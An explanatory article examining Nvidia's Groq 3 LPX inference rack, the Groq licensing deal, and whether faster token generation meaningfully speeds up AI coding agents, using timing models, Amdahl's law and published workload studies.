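# Why Nvidia pitched Groq 3 LPX at AI agents: the demand for fast token generation

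## What Nvidia announced and what its argument assumes

Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 processors from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Its only job is to generate a language model's output very quickly for each person or program waiting for it. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and running a trained model is called inference. Most inference on Nvidia's hardware happens on GPUs, which carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. LPX uses a different kind of chip, the language processing unit (LPU), which the start-up Groq designed. Nvidia sells LPX to supplement Vera Rubin NVL72, its 2026 rack of 72 Rubin GPUs.

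On 24 August 2026, at Hot Chips, a yearly conference where chip designers present new processors, Nvidia (2026) announced that LPX was in full production. It aimed the announcement at companies that run AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It generates text, calls a tool such as a test runner, reads the result and generates again. Each pass through the loop is a turn, and a long job can take hundreds of turns. Nvidia argued that an agent generating text over so many turns needs each one to be quick, and its main example was programming. It said LPX makes possible "coding in minutes versus hours" and gives agents responses four times faster than the nearest alternative, but it did not name the coding task or the alternative. It also cited a record of about 3,400 tokens per second, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had measured on a mid-sized open model.

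Nvidia uses "interactivity" to mean per-user speed, the rate at which one user or agent receives tokens. The company had two uses in mind for higher per-user speed. An agent could finish the same work sooner, or it could read more files and run more tests without making the user wait longer than before.

### From the Groq deal to the August announcement

Groq (unrelated to the chatbot Grok) had offered its LPUs as a faster and cheaper alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. On 24 December 2025 the two companies announced a deal that the press valued at $20 billion. Accounts still differ on what Nvidia got. *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX量产* (樊, 2026), a brief for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, called the deal the largest acquisition in Nvidia's history. *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) described it as a licence that came with some senior hires. *NVIDIA’s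 Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (ServeTheHome, 2026) called it an "acquihire", which means buying a company to get its staff.

The companies' own documents clearly describe the deal as a licence. Groq announced that the licence to its inference technology was non-exclusive. Under it, Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia, while Groq continued as an independent company under a new chief executive. They had moved by the end of the month, according to Groq's law firm, Paul Hastings (2025). The accounts in Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) match this and add that Nvidia bought no shares in Groq, existing products or customer contracts. They put the price at $13.0 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. The total is about $3 billion less than the press reported, and Nvidia did not explain the difference.

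Nvidia did not buy Groq, but the same accounts show what it thought it was paying for. It booked $2.5 billion for the existing technology and $14.4 billion, about 85 per cent of the recorded value, as goodwill. Goodwill is the accounting term for whatever a buyer pays beyond the assets it can separately identify. Nvidia attributed it mainly to the workforce and to future development of the licensed designs.

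This supports the argument US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) made in a March letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name", possibly to avoid an antitrust review. They conceded that other firms may still license the LPU, but the licence is worth much less to those firms once the engineers who would have improved the chip work for Nvidia. Huang's description of the deal is probably the fairest short one. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of his March keynote, he said that the company had acquired the team and licensed the technology.

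Groq's remaining business is a cloud service that rents out inference on its LPUs to outside developers. In August, Groq said it would also install LPX racks, which makes it a customer for machines that descend from its own design. Downing (2026) reported in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that former engineers sued Groq's board in October, alleging that it had kept billions from other shareholders.

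The emphasis on agents took a few months to appear. In the passage that Warren and Blumenthal quote from Huang's email to staff about the deal, Huang wrote of using Groq's processors for "AI inference and real-time workloads". Nvidia emphasized agents when it unveiled LPX on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its own conference. Nvidia (2026) described the rack as designed for agentic systems, which need quick responses and must handle a great deal of text at once.

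The August announcement resembles the one in March, when Nvidia said that seven new chips for the Vera Rubin platform, including the Groq 3 LPU, were "in full production". Huang thanked Samsung on stage for manufacturing the LP30, the generation of LPU used in LPX. (ServeTheHome later wrote that Nvidia buys the chips from Groq, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's remark.) The racks, however, were to follow in the second half of the year. On 31 May Nvidia (2026) described the whole Vera Rubin platform, including LPX, as "ramping into full production", with production shipments starting in the autumn.

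The main news in August was that a complete rack was in production, whereas in March it had been a chip. Nvidia could also cite, for the first time, a speed measurement by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, and a commitment to the product from a cloud company, Nebius. It did not report any racks running for customers. According to Nvidia's technical post on the launch, the system that Artificial Analysis tested was in Nvidia's own data centres. In its quarterly results that month, Nvidia listed partners already running Vera Rubin racks, but it reported only that LPX was in full production.

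### How a language model serves an agent

The case for LPX depends on how long each step takes when a model answers a request. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop shows the wrong delivery dates. The token counts below are round numbers for illustration.

In the first turn, the agent's software sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a few source files, which total 20,000 tokens. The model first processes this input in a stage called prefill. Because all 20,000 tokens are available from the start, the hardware can work on many of them at once, which suits GPUs very well. For each token, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it will need when processing later tokens. The server stores these in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for its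 entire context (all the tokens it takes into account at a given turn) each time it writes a new token.

The model then starts to write, in a stage called decode. It produces one token at a time, adding each to the context before producing the next. For every token, the hardware has to read the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the KV cache. Here the model writes 400 tokens, containing a little reasoning and a command to run the shop's tests, which takes four seconds at 100 tokens per second. The tests then run for twenty seconds, during which the model does no work for this developer.

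The tests fail and print an error report of 3,000 tokens, which opens the second turn. The context has grown to 23,400 tokens, made up of the original input, the model's output and the report. Prefill needs to cover only the report if the server has kept the KV cache, but it starts again from the beginning if the server has discarded the cache to make room for other users. The context grows like this at every turn, and Nvidia says it can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens over a long session.

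This time the model writes 5,000 tokens as it reasons about the error and produces a corrected file. Nvidia uses the same number as an example in its technical post. Generating them takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second, and about a second and a half at the speed of the August record. Nvidia adds that the most popular agent tools run closer to 60 tokens per second, and at that rate the developer would wait 83 seconds.

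The time for any turn can be written as

T = P + N/s + W

where P is the time for prefill, N the number of tokens the model writes, s the per-user speed, and W the time the tools take. Faster generation raises s, and so it shrinks the middle term and leaves W where it was. (Prefill can become faster too, but in Nvidia's scheme that is a job for the GPUs.)

While the model writes the developer's corrected file, the server is usually decoding for other users too. It combines their requests so that a single pass produces the next token for each user. The number of requests in the pass is the batch size. A large batch is economical because the hardware fetches the weights once for the whole batch. It also raises throughput, the total output across all users, which operators often state per megawatt of power. But the highest per-user speeds require very small batches, as Nvidia's engineers acknowledge,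 and then far fewer users share the cost of each pass.

Speculative decoding partly avoids the limit of generating one token at a time. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass, which it can do because they are already written down, much as the input is during prefill. Say the draft model proposes six tokens for a line in the corrected file, and the main model accepts the first four and rejects the fifth. The server keeps the four, puts the main model's own choice in fifth place and discards the sixth guess. One pass of the main model has then produced five tokens instead of the one that ordinary decoding would produce. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, a bad draft model wastes time but does not make the answer worse.

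### Five premises

Nvidia has not set out its case for LPX as a formal argument. Its announcements, Huang's keynote and the product pages nevertheless fit together as one, with five premises:

1. The speed at which a model generates tokens limits what agents can do.
2. GPUs alone cannot give each user enough of that speed at an acceptable cost.
3. LPX, working with GPUs, can.
4. Customers will pay more for faster tokens.
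5. LPX provides them better than rival chips do.

If all five hold, a company that runs agents for paying users has good reason to install LPX racks beside its GPUs.

In its launch-day blog post, Nvidia makes its most direct claim that generation speed limits agents. It calls the problem "decode latency". An agent writes one token at a time, so small delays add up over a long chain of steps. For this argument to hold, N/s must be a large part of T in the formula above. If an agent spends most of its time waiting for tests to run, a faster model will not finish the job much sooner.

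In March, Huang argued against relying on GPUs alone, using a chart that plotted total throughput against the speed each user gets. He said NVL72 is the right machine for most of the chart and hard to beat there. But at the far end, which he puts at a thousand tokens per second per user rather than 400 in Nvidia's transcript, he said it "runs out of steam" because it cannot move data from memory fast enough. Taken literally, this is a claim about the physical limits of GPUs. Nvidia's argument would be nearly as strong if GPUs could reach the speed a customer wants, but only with batches so small that the tokens cost too much.

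Nvidia divides the work between the GPUs, which handle prefill, and the LPUs, which keep data in fast on-chip memory and take over some or all of decode. On its product page, Nvidia projects that the two racks together will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on models with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). That figure is for the pair, not for LPX alone. The model in the August speed test was far smaller, with 31 billion parameters.

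The premise about price is that some customers will pay more for faster tokens, which would let operators make money from LPX's speed. Huang expects the market for tokens to split into tiers, as other commodity markets have, and he imagined a top tier at $150 per million tokens where an ordinary one might cost $3 or $6. He said operators whose work is mostly high-volume should stay with GPUs alone, while those with a lot of coding to serve might add LPX to about a quarter of their data centre. The premise about price could hold even if the one about agents is partly wrong. A programmer watching the screen may pay to have the wait cut from 50 seconds to two, even if the whole project still ends on the same day.

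Other companies also make chips for fast inference, so a customer could accept everything Nvidia says about agents, GPUs and prices and still buy from one of them. Nvidia's case against these rivals relies on its claim to be four times faster than the nearest alternative, which ServeTheHome took to be a machine from the chip company Cerebras.

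## How much of an agent's time goes on generating tokens

An agent finishes when its last turn ends, so a job takes as long as all its turns put together. Adding up the formula for a single turn gives

T = Σ (p + n/s + u)

where p, n and u are each turn's prefill time, output tokens and tool time, and s is the per-user speed as before. What matters for Nvidia's premise is how much of the total the middle term makes up.

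The terms add because each step has to wait for the one before. The agent can't run a test until the model has finished writing the command, and the model can't react to the result until the test has ended. *SPORK* (2026), a proposal for speeding agents up, describes this step-by-step approach as the dominant way of running them. A person using a chatbot can start reading before the reply is finished, but a tool can't use half a command. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for token generation, makes the same point about customer-service agents, whose turns nobody reads until they are complete. In eight sample episodes, 86 per cent of the tokens were reasoning that neither the customer nor any tool received. So an agent, unlike a chatbot, can benefit from generating tokens faster than a person can read.

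An agent's context grows from turn to turn. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged about 4,300 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI). On turns when the context grew, it gained 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average. In a 33-minute Claude Code session in Nvidia's *Building for the Rising Complexity of Agentic Systems with Extreme Co-Design*, the context grew from 15,000 tokens to 156,000. The agent then replaced most of it with a summary and continued from about 20,000. Such reductions can be common. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), a research agent's median context rose from 9,764 tokens on the first call to 68,118 on the thirtieth, but nine in ten of its multi-call sessions included at least one reduction.

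Prefill can be quick even with a long context if the server still holds the KV cache. For a turn with 21,600 tokens of context, *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) puts prefill at about 0.15 seconds with the cache and 2 seconds without it. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, the cache covered 96 per cent of input tokens.

An agent's delays add up over a session, but they don't grow like compound interest. Nvidia writes that they "compound" across hundreds of requests per session. If the turns are alike, doubling their number doubles T at any speed, so the ratio between the slow run and the fast run stays the same. Faster generation therefore saves more minutes in a long session than in a short one, but the same share of the time.

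### From one turn to a whole session

In Nvidia's example, a model writes 5,000 tokens. This takes 83 seconds at 60 tokens per second, the speed Nvidia gives for popular agent tools, and about 1.5 seconds at the record speed of 3,431, which is 57 times faster. Nvidia's figure of 60 seems fair because Zhu and colleagues estimated Codex's median decode speed at 61 tokens per second.

The choice of 5,000 tokens favors LPX more. The chip analyst Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, takes the gap between 1.5 seconds and the 50 seconds needed at 100 tokens per second, and asks readers to multiply it across dozens or hundreds of steps. But few steps are that long in the *TraceLab* sessions, where the median turn produced 214 tokens and only about 1% of turns exceeded 6,571 tokens in Claude Code or 3,508 in Codex. Nvidia doesn't say whether its 5,000 tokens belong to one turn or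 several. Generating 214 tokens takes 3.6 seconds at 60 tokens per second and 0.06 seconds at 3,431, so the faster rate saves about 3.5 seconds on a median turn, compared with 48 in Peddie's example.

Suppose an agent's session has 200 turns, each with one second of prefill, ten seconds of tool time and 500 generated tokens, which is between the averages for Codex (415) and Claude Code (690). At 60 tokens per second, generation takes 8.3 seconds per turn, so each turn lasts 19.3 seconds and the session takes about 64 minutes. At 3,431 tokens per second, generation takes 0.15 seconds per turn, so each turn lasts 11.1 seconds and the session takes 37 minutes. Generating tokens 57 times faster makes the whole session only 1.7 times faster.

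If the tools need only one second per turn, the session shrinks from 34 minutes to 7, making it 4.8 times as fast. The chip and the model's output are the same in both cases.

There is a ceiling on such gains. Let f be the share of the original time that goes on decode, and let k be the factor by which decode speeds up. The new run takes (1 − f) + f/k of the old time, so

gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

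and however large k becomes, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With ten-second tools, decode takes 43 per cent of the session at 60 tokens per second, which puts the ceiling at 1.8. With one-second tools it takes 81 per cent and the ceiling is 5.2.

LPX gets close to the ceiling in both cases, but a much slower system would get most of the way there too. For the very large models that many customers will want, Nvidia promises more than 400 tokens per second per user, far below the record on a mid-sized model. At 400, the session with ten-second tools takes 41 minutes, and raising the speed to 3,431 saves only four more. With one-second tools, the session takes 11 minutes at 400 and 7 at 3,431.

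Nvidia named no task for "coding in minutes versus hours". If the phrase means cutting two hours to ten minutes, the task has to run 12 times faster. Even with infinitely fast generation, that is possible only if decode takes at least 92 per cent of the original time. With the actual speed-up of 57 times, decode has to take at least 93 per cent. Decode takes a much smaller share of the time in both versions of the worked session.

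### Where measured agents spend their time

Researchers have published many profiles of agents since late 2025, with different estimates of how much of the time goes on generation. The *TraceLab* logs are the most useful for judging Nvidia's claim because they record ordinary work, by 43 developers over about eight months. The developers were mostly building research systems, so their tests and experiments may run longer than those of a programmer maintaining a website.

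Zhu and colleagues split the logs into requests, each of which begins with an instruction from the developer and may take many turns. Over all requests, the model accounted for 41 per cent of the response time and tools for 60 per cent (the two overlap slightly). The average request took 4.3 minutes, but the median was 38 seconds. Median time per request was 28.8 seconds for the model and 0.3 seconds for tools. The averages and medians differ so much because a few tool calls were very slow. Calls of more than a minute made up 4 per cent of all calls but 85 per cent of tool time.

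A developer who sends an ordinary request mostly waits for the model, but tools take up most of agents' total running time. Nvidia's "minutes versus hours" claim is about long jobs, which are the ones that use slow tools. Those jobs are also rare, since only one request in a hundred took longer than 44 minutes.

In benchmarks, the model usually takes up a larger share of the time. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code on five sets of tasks, using two open models on a pair of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. One was Gemma 4 31B, which later set the LPX speed record. The model accounted for 71 to 98 per cent of the running time. As long as the KV cache stayed in memory, decode made up at least 91 per cent of the model's time. This is about the most favourable result for fast generation in the literature.

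*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of agents, and its results are less favourable to LPX. In five of the ten applications it measured, tools and other software took at least as much time as the model. The worst cases for LPX were an agent that operates a desktop computer and one that carries out machine-learning research, which spends most of its time waiting for experiments.

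Smaller studies found shares between these. *AgentCgroup* (2026) covers 144 software tasks with two models, and *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) includes SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, on two sets of programming problems. The table below converts the shares into upper limits on the gain from faster decode. The true limits are somewhat lower, because the calculation treats all of the model's time as time that faster decode could remove.

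| Study | Work | Time outside the model | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis | 2–4% | 25–50 times |
| Yuan and colleagues | Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | Up to 18% | At least 5.6 times |
| Yuan and colleagues | Questions needing web research (GAIA) | Up to 29% | At least 3.5 times |
| *AgentCgroup* | Software tasks, excluding start-up | 20% or 35%, by model | 5.0 or 2.9 times |
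| *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* | Programming problems | 25% or 38%, by benchmark | 4.0 or 2.6 times |
| *SPORK* | Web browsing | 37% | 2.7 times |
| Zhu and colleagues | Everyday coding | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Chang and colleagues | Operating a desktop | Over 70% | Under 1.4 times |
| Chang and colleagues | Machine-learning research | 90% | 1.1 times |

Only the data-analysis tasks clearly allow a twelvefold gain. For coding, the maximum gain ranges from 1.7 times to just under 6 times, and everyday use is at the bottom of that range.

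Part of the spread comes from differences in how fast the model was running. In the runs that Yuan and colleagues timed without memory pressure, the model generated only 30 to 34 tokens per second for each request, about half of what Nvidia calls typical. An agent that spends 82 per cent of its time on the model at 30 tokens per second would spend about 70 per cent there at 60, and the most it could gain from faster generation would fall from a 5.6-fold speedup to a 3.3-fold one. Chang and colleagues warn that the same application can look limited by the model on one system and by its tools on another. As ordinary GPU serving gets faster, LPX therefore has less time left to save.

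The split between "model" and "tool" time is also imprecise. A coding agent can hand part of its job to a sub-agent, which is another copy of the loop with its own context. Yuan and colleagues count a sub-agent's entire run as one tool call, although a model spends much of that run generating tokens. On the web-research questions, these calls lasted five to fifteen minutes on average, depending on the model. The *TraceLab* logs also include delegated work among the slow tools, along with the agent's questions to its user. A faster model would therefore shorten some of the time counted as tool use.

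There is also an error in the other direction, because Zhu and colleagues count the wait for the first token, which covers prefill and any queue at the server, as generation. They estimate that wait at 3.1 seconds per turn for Codex. An average Codex turn of 415 tokens then takes about 6.8 seconds to decode, so faster decoding would not shorten nearly a third of the "generation" time. With a wait that long, the worked session with one-second tools would speed up by a factor of 2.9 instead of 4.8. Both errors can't be properly corrected with the data from any of the studies, and a maximum speedup of about two times for everyday coding is probably as precise an estimate as the evidence supports.

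### Do agents use 15 times as many tokens?

Nvidia often supports its case by saying that agents consume 15 times as many tokens as chat, but it has attributed the figure to different sources. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* credits "OpenRouter data", from a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of models. A technical Nvidia post on the same results cites OpenRouter's *State of AI*, a report on usage up to November 2025. Nvidia's account of the 33-minute session credits Anthropic instead.

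The Anthropic figure is the older one. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post from June, quotes the company's description of its research tool. Anthropic said that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as chats. Nvidia applies the multi-agent figure to agents in general.

More recent OpenRouter data give a lower multiple. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports averages from a sample of requests made between June and October 2026. An agent request used 48,282 tokens and a coding request 61,007, five to six times the 9,477 used for other tasks. But an agent makes many requests in one job, so the multiple per job can be much higher. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* puts agentic coding at about 1,000 times the tokens of a chat about code. The figure of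 15 therefore means little unless it is stated as per request or per job.

Even a correct multiple would be a poor guide to the amount of decode, because nearly all the tokens are input. If the context in the worked session grows by 1,750 tokens a turn and the agent never shortens it, the model reads 1,750 tokens on the first turn, 3,500 on the second, and about 35 million in total over 200 turns. It writes 100,000 tokens over the same turns. The proportion is much the same in practice, with 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens in the *TraceLab* logs, or nearly 300 to one. Most of that input comes from the KV cache, which the server has to store and read.

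High token counts are thus mainly an argument for memory and good caching. Nvidia seems to recognize this, since two of the three posts use the figure to promote its GPU racks. High token counts concern decode only because long contexts slow generation somewhat. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex's decode speed fell by about a quarter, from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 with 185,000.

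### Slow tools, parallel agents and human review

The most obvious objection to Nvidia's premise is that builds and tests are slow. In the worked session, cutting the time per tool call from ten seconds to one, with the model still at 60 tokens per second, shortens the session from 64 minutes to 34. That saves slightly more time than LPX does on its own. Combining faster tools with LPX shortens the session to 7 minutes, about a ninth of the original time.

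Fast generation is still useful despite this objection, but a customer also has to speed up the tools, sometimes before anything else. Chang and colleagues found that storing and reusing search results cut the time one application spent on searches by 19 per cent. Nvidia also sells a processor, the Vera CPU, partly to run agents' tools faster. As tools speed up, f rises and fast decode becomes more useful. Some waits will not shrink much, though. An experiment that trains a model for an hour still takes most of an hour however well the agent's software runs.

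Parallel agents are a stronger challenge, because they can save time without any special chip. A developer with ten unrelated bugs can give one to each of ten agents. Each agent may generate only 60 tokens per second, but all ten fixes take only as long as the slowest one, and the operator can decode for all ten agents cheaply in one batch. Parallel work can also help within a single job. In the post that Willison quotes, Anthropic says that running several sub-agents and several tools at once cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex queries.

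Most coding tasks have fewer truly parallel parts than research does, according to Anthropic's post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*. An agent can search five folders at once, but it can't fix an error until a test has revealed it. Coding agents have come to split up their work somewhat more since that post in 2025. In the session that Nvidia traced, 225 of the 283 requests came from sub-agents, but the main agent still took 58 turns, each of which had to wait for the one before. Parallel agents therefore remove most of the need for LPX when the jobs are unrelated, but not when one job has a long chain of dependent steps. In that case, the formula for T applies to the longest chain.

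Waiting for people may slow an agent's work more than running tools or generating tokens does, because someone has to read what the agent wrote and decide what to ask next. Zhu and colleagues found that waiting for the human took up 92 per cent of the time across whole sessions. Much of that is people going home and leaving a session open, so Zhu and colleagues also capped each gap at an hour. Waiting for the human still took 64 per cent of the time and the model took 14.5 per cent, so even infinitely fast generation would make sessions at most 1.2 times as fast.

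That cap still favors the objection, since an hour's gap may be a meeting or lunch. The median gap is 1.4 minutes and the median request takes 38 seconds, so a typical full exchange between developer and agent takes about two minutes. Removing the model's 28.8 seconds would cut that to roughly a minute and a half. The developer would get through about 1.3 times as many exchanges, which is a useful gain but far short of turning hours into minutes. Quicker answers might also shorten the human gaps, because people who expect to wait four minutes start doing something else and come back late, but the logs can't show whether that happens.

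### A waiting developer and an overnight run

The value of speed also depends on whether anyone is waiting. Nvidia's premise is strongest for a developer at the screen, who mostly sends short requests in which the model takes most of the time. That developer would notice a request taking ten seconds instead of 38.

Finishing sooner matters little when an agent runs overnight, because nobody is there to use the result at two in the morning instead of five. Jobs that take all night are also likely to depend on slow tools. The machine-learning agent that Chang and colleagues measured could run for several hours and spent 90 per cent of its time running experiments. Even if generating tokens took no time, a ten-hour run would still take nine hours.

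An overnight agent could, however, use the speed to think more in the same time, and the ceiling on T does not apply to that use. In the worked session, a model takes 8.3 seconds to generate 500 tokens at 60 tokens per second. At 3,431 tokens per second, it could generate about 28,600 in that time. The agent could consider several fixes before each test and perhaps need fewer tests. Some evidence supports this. On one set of data tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that Gemma took 18 turns on average when it reasoned before acting and 109 when it did not, although its tendency to repeat failed edits inflated the second number.

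More tokens do not reliably produce better work, though. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that, across eight leading models on a standard coding benchmark, accuracy often peaked at moderate token use and then levelled off. Runs of the same task could differ thirtyfold in the tokens they used, and the longer runs were not more accurate. An agent running at 57 times the speed could easily produce more text overnight without making any more progress.

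## Why speed for one user competes with total output

GPUs produce tokens in enormous numbers, but any gain in speed for one user reduces the total. That makes it difficult for GPUs alone to give each user enough speed at an acceptable cost.

### Three ways to measure a fast system

Besides per-user speed and throughput, operators track the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Per-user speed counts only the tokens that arrive after that wait.

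A system can do very well on one of these and badly on the others. In July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, reported a benchmark result of 441,740 tokens per second with 16,384 requests running at once. That is very high throughput, but each request averaged only 27 tokens per second, and one in twenty waited more than 5.77 seconds for its first token.

Software changes can also improve one measure while worsening another. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a change to SGLang, a program for serving models, that stopped long prefills from delaying decode. Output throughput rose by 141 per cent and the longest gaps between tokens almost disappeared, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 seconds to 59.

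That wait matters a lot for agents because their turns are short. Some benchmarks therefore report end-to-end speed, which is the number of output tokens divided by the time from request to last token. For example, an answer of 444 tokens that starts after two seconds and then arrives at 160 tokens per second has an end-to-end speed of 93 tokens per second. Raising the per-user speed to 1,000 tokens per second only about doubles the end-to-end speed, to 182.

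### What the hardware does in one pass

In each decode pass, the hardware has to read the model's weights and the KV cache of every user in the batch. With a small batch it does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so the processor spends most of the pass waiting for memory. The time for a pass is roughly

t = (M + b × c) / R + L

where M is the size of the weights, b the batch size, c the size of one user's KV cache, R the memory bandwidth (how much data the chips can read per second) and L the time the chips spend communicating with each other. In ordinary decoding each user gets one token per pass, so per-user speed is 1/t and throughput is b/t.

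A dense model uses every weight to produce every token. One with 31 billion parameters, the size of the model in the August speed test, takes up 31 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight. Nvidia specifies a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for a Rubin GPU, so reading the weights once takes 1.4 milliseconds. One GPU can therefore make at most about 710 passes per second, even if it serves a single user whose KV cache is negligible.

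The table adds the KV cache, assuming for illustration that each user's takes up 2 gigabytes.

| Users in the batch | Time per pass | Per-user speed (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 ms | 670 | 670 |
| 8 | 2.1 ms | 470 | 3,700 |
| 32 | 4.3 ms | 230 | 7,400 |
| 128 | 13.0 ms | 77 | 9,800 |

Going from one user to eight is a bargain for the operator. Throughput rises more than fivefold, and each user loses only 30 per cent of the speed. Going from 32 to 128 is much less attractive, since throughput rises by a third while each user's speed falls by two-thirds. By then the GPU spends most of the pass reading caches. Users share the weights, but each cache belongs to one user, so a bigger batch doesn't make it any cheaper to read. However large the batch, throughput in this example can't exceed R/c, or 11,000 tokens per second. (The GPU's 288 gigabytes of memory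 would be full at 128 users anyway.)

Long agent sessions make this worse because their caches grow. At 4 gigabytes per cache, the limit on throughput halves to 5,500 tokens per second, and every user in a large batch gets slower output too. The formula also overestimates GPU speed because it ignores calculation time, which can become the bottleneck in large batches.

Most of the very large models that agents use are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them for any one token. For a single user, the hardware reads little more than it would for a mid-sized dense model. But different users' tokens use different experts, so the GPUs read more of the full model as the batch grows. Operators then need larger batches to benefit from sharing the weights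 among users.

### Using more GPUs, or getting more tokens from each pass

One of the two main ways to get more speed than a single GPU can give is tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculation across several GPUs so that each reads only part of the weights. Eight Rubin GPUs could read the 31 gigabytes in 0.18 milliseconds, but they have to combine their results before the next calculation can start, usually twice in every layer. Suppose the model has 60 layers and each exchange takes five microseconds. The exchanges then add 0.6 milliseconds to every pass, and the eight GPUs complete about 1,290 passes per second, only 1.8 times as many as one GPU. Even 72 GPUs would reach only about 1,610, assuming the exchanges took no longer with more chips.

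Operators have to split the work of running the largest models in some way, whether they want speed or not. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Quilici and colleagues note that it doesn't fit on a single server of Nvidia's B200 GPUs.

When only a few users share a pass, communication may limit speed more than memory does. At 4 bits per weight, the 49 billion parameters that DeepSeek V4 Pro uses for each token take up about 25 gigabytes. Eight Rubin GPUs splitting them evenly could read them in 0.14 milliseconds, which would allow about 7,000 passes per second. Real systems are many times slower, probably because much of the time goes on communication and other overheads. Huang's explanation, that GPUs cannot move data from memory fast enough, therefore seems incomplete for this kind of model with so few users.

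Speculative decoding, the other option, gets more tokens out of each pass. If the draft model's guesses yield three tokens per pass on average, a single GPU making 710 passes per second produces about 2,100 tokens per second, before accounting for the time spent drafting. This works best in small batches, when the processor would otherwise be idle while it waits for memory. In a large batch, checking guesses that turn out to be wrong takes processing time from other users.

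Operators already combine these methods. One Vera Rubin set-up in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* uses eight GPUs, four for prefill and four for decode, and drafts three tokens at a time.

Better software can improve both speed for each user and total output. In Nvidia's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack*, engineers served an earlier Kimi model to coding agents on 24 GPUs. They added speculative decoding, sent requests to the GPUs that already held the relevant cache, separated prefill from decode and moved some of the cache to other memory. Together, these changes roughly tripled throughput per GPU and delivered tokens to each user faster. The operator still has to choose between speed and total output afterwards.

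GPUs can plausibly generate a thousand tokens per second on a mid-sized model with speculative decoding, more GPUs per user, or both. Huang said GPUs run out of steam at that speed, but it is not a physical limit for a model of that size. The important question is how much total output the operator gives up to reach that speed.

### The efficiency curve

Power limits how much hardware many data centres can run, so operators often judge a system by its throughput per megawatt. They plot this against per-user speed. Each point on the chart represents one set-up serving a certain number of simultaneous users. A curve connects the points that no other set-up beats on both measures.

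For the single GPU in the table, the formula gives the shape of the curve directly. If s is the per-user speed and communication takes no time, then

throughput = (R − s × M) / c

This is a straight line, so each additional token per second for every user reduces total output by 15.5 tokens per second. As total output shrinks, the same loss becomes a larger share of what remains. Raising the per-user speed from 200 to 400 tokens per second cuts throughput from 7,900 to 4,800, or by 39 per cent. Raising it from 400 to 600 cuts throughput to 1,700, a drop of 65 per cent. The GPU still needs its power supply when it serves fewer users, so throughput per megawatt falls too. Real GPUs can go faster than this line allows by using more chips for each user, but that also takes a lot of power.

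Nvidia showed such curves for its own products at Hot Chips. According to ServeTheHome, output from Vera Rubin GPUs tapered off quickly at high per-user speeds, and adding LPUs extended the curve to as much as five times the speed. But total efficiency fell as the LPUs did more of the work. GPUs alone were still the most efficient choice for operators who can accept slow responses.

The shape of the curve also makes it easy to misread comparisons between two generations of GPU. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, a guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, sensibly recommends comparing systems at the same per-user speed, but the result still depends heavily on which speed is chosen. One example is an older GPU with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, about that of Nvidia's previous generation, running the same 31-billion-parameter model. At 50 tokens per second per user, the Rubin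 GPU has 3.2 times the older GPU's throughput. At 240 tokens per second, the older GPU can barely serve one user, and the Rubin GPU has 26 times its throughput.

### What GPUs achieve on agent work

Three benchmarks published in 2026 test how well hardware serves agents. They all replay recorded sessions, with pauses where the agent used a tool, so that every system handles the same kind of traffic.

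Artificial Analysis launched its AgentPerf test in June. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes sessions of up to 200 turns in which open models fixed problems in public code, with requests averaging about 27,000 input tokens. The test added agents until the system could no longer meet a target. The targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. Three-quarters of requests had to reach the target speed, and the limit on time to first token ranged from ten seconds at the slowest target to three at the fastest.

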